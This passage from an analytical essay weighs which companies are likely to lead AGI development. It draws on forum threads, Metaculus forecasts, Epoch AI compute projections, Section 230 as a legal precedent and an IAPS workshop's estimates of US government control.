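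One commenter had heard that Amazon played such a small part because its computing was too scattered for the largest training runs. Someone replied that few runs were too big for a single Amazon data centre, and that the real obstacle was Amazon's high profit margins. Amazon could overcome either obstacle, by building a bigger campus or cutting its prices, if it wanted a customer badly enough. An assessor who finds that a firm is unimportant should therefore ask what it would cost the firm to become important.

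The other judgement comes from a thread, *Are index funds still a good investment*, written around late 2020, judging by its references to the pandemic and a regulatory case. One participant would have been quite surprised if none of Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook, Amazon and Tesla became a major player in transformative AI. Another agreed for 2028 but not for 2040, when they would be mildly surprised if any of the six were near the cutting edge. A reply argued that the technology giants had become harder to displace, noting that Microsoft had done much better after Google's rise than IBM had after Microsoft's.

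Six years later, the list looks good. Google and OpenAI are among the leading developers, Microsoft and Amazon supply them or their rivals, and Meta owns a large share of the world's chips. Tesla matters less, although Elon Musk's other companies matter a lot. The list omitted Anthropic, which didn't exist yet, and Nvidia, although someone else in the thread suggested that Nvidia should replace Netflix in the usual group of leading technology stocks.

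The argument about 2040 can't be settled yet, but the exit rates from the worked example help show what each side must believe. If each of the six firms independently had a 3% chance of dropping out each year, the chance of all six being gone after 20 years would be about 1%. At 10% a year, it would be about 46%. The sceptic must therefore believe either that technology giants drop out at rates like those of labs, or that a single shock will remove most of them together. A shock is easier to believe, given that smartphones brought down both Nokia and BlackBerry.

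The sceptic's side also had an example from electric cars and solar power. A participant tried to work out which companies an investor in 2008 would have chosen to profit from them. Honda and Toyota had done poorly since then, and Evergreen Solar had become worthless, although demand for both technologies had grown. Someone objected that an investor would soon have found Tesla, which listed its shares in 2010. That is true, but Tesla wasn't on the 2008 list, so its case supports updating a list often more than trusting an old one.

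### Forecasts of who will be first

Metaculus also asks directly which company will develop AGI first, in *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025).

| Date | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% | 61 |
| November 2025 | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% | 61 |
| June 2026 | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% | 78 |

The November figures appeared beside another Metaculus question. Between November and June, Anthropic gained almost nine percentage points and moved from third to second. Most of that gain came from everyone else, whose combined share fell from about 26% to 19%, while only about two points came from Alphabet and OpenAI's share hardly changed. Forecasters seem to have become more confident that one of the current leaders would be first.

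Anthropic had done very well in those months, with its revenue run rate rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. It makes sense for forecasters to respond to a quarter like that if AGI is only a few years away, but they may be giving too much weight to recent news if it is decades away. The June figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's November lead, so the order may have changed since.

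These percentages deserve less trust than their decimal places suggest. By late October, 98 people had made a forecast, compared with about 1,900 on the question of when general AI will arrive. The question is due to stay open until the end of 2075 if nobody develops AGI sooner, so forecasters may not learn for decades whether they were right. Alphabet is the favourite, but the forecast gives a two-thirds chance that somebody else will be first.

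Other forecasters have agreed about Google. The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favorite to develop the first AGI in two markets on Manifold, where people bet play money. It also reported odds of 11–15% on Kalshi and Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI in the following year. That is a different question, because a company can announce AGI without having built it, or keep it secret after building it.

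Reaching AGI first may also matter less than it seems. In June, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 5% chance that an AI company would dominate the economy five years after AGI. An assessor shouldn't treat Alphabet's 33% chance of being first as a 33% chance of lasting control.

### Why early leads might last

AI can speed up AI research, which is one reason to expect today's leaders to stay ahead. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast suggests that this speedup has begun. But faster research doesn't necessarily lengthen a lead measured in months. Suppose one lab follows the same path as another, two months behind. If both gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the gap is about 2.3 points. If AI doubles the speed of both, the gap grows to 4.7 points, but the follower is still two months behind.

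For the lead to grow in months as well, the leader needs an advantage that the follower won't gain by reaching the same stage, such as more compute or secret methods. Even a constant two-month lead could matter if progress became fast enough. The median forecast on Metaculus is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will come 28 months after a weak form of AGI, which would give a rival plenty of time to close a two-month gap. But forecasters give a 25% chance that it will take less than eight and a half months. Two months would then be about a quarter of the period, and the leader might make important decisions alone.

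Compute could also become more concentrated. In a scenario from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic go from using 20% of the world's AI compute to roughly 80% within five years. This assumes that their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world total triples. If theirs grew 3.5-fold a year instead, their share would reach only 43%, so the result depends heavily on a small difference in growth rates. Epoch AI calls the projection naive and warns that there isn't enough evidence for a stable trend.

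The projection also can't continue for long. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3% of American GDP. Once the two labs used most of the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. New entrants would struggle to get chips, but the two leaders would depend even more on Nvidia, TSMC and other chipmakers. The projection doesn't indicate which of the two labs would be ahead.

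Legal precedents can outlast a company's technical lead. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, then a leading online service, could be liable for what its users posted because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, which protects websites from most such claims. Prodigy lost its importance within a few years, but Section 230 still shapes the internet. A lab that helps to write an early AI law could have similar influence long after it has left the frontier. California's definitions have already spread to New York and Illinois, so a company that influenced California's text also had some influence on the other two states' texts.

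Early AI rules may be less durable than Section 230. California reviews its definitions every year, New York rewrote its law before it took effect, and Congress could replace these laws. Section 230 also has no numerical threshold to become outdated, whereas a threshold of 10²⁶ operations will probably cover hundreds of models by 2030. Assessors should therefore give firms more credit for influencing a law's structure, such as a duty to report incidents, than for influencing a number in it.

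### Why they might not

Rivals copy technical advances quickly. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected the United States to lead in AI by about two months at the start of 2027 on each of three measures, though only 49 people had forecast. If good ideas reach everyone within months, a long-term assessment should give little weight to a technical lead and more to compute, because firms with the same ideas will differ mainly in how many chips they can use to apply and improve them.

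New firms also keep arriving. Anthropic and xAI both reached or approached the frontier within about two years of their founding. Metaculus' *Number of New Leading AI Labs* (2024) asks how many more labs will become leading ones that quickly before 2030. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a 50% chance of none or one, 33% of two or three, and 12% of four or five, based on 41 forecasters.

Ranking labs for 2040 is risky because new ones may enter, but this matters less for ranking suppliers. Any new lab will need chips, and unless it has billions of dollars and years to spare, it will have to rent them. An assessor who expects high turnover among labs should therefore give more weight to cloud companies and chip makers. Amazon, for example, has become important to AGI mainly through Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

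A government could also take control. In June, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that the US government would control an American AI company or project before 2029 at 23%. The longer-term forecasts in October gave an 87% chance that the group developing the first AGI would be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project.

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a workshop that produced a higher estimate. Participants assumed that somebody in the United States would be the first to develop a very advanced system, which they called AIR-10, and would do so by 2035. They estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it.

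| Kind of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Government-led consortium | 14% |
| Single private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalised private company | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |

These add up to 34%. Forecasters gave 28% and subject experts gave 40%. Participants' 90% confidence intervals ran on average from 11% to 61%. Part of the difference from Metaculus may come from how people classify a private contractor working under government direction, which could count as either a for-profit corporation or a government project.

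A government laboratory accounts for only 4 of the 34 percentage points. A contractor, a nationalised company or a company acting under legal compulsion would still use a private firm's researchers and methods, and a consortium probably would too. State control would therefore change who makes the decisions more than who builds the system. The leading lab might keep much of its influence over how the system works but lose the power to decide when and to whom to release it.

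Participants also gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian department, would control such a project. For questions about release and use, an assessor who takes these estimates seriously should assess the relevant government departments as well as the firms and give the firms' own safety policies less weight.
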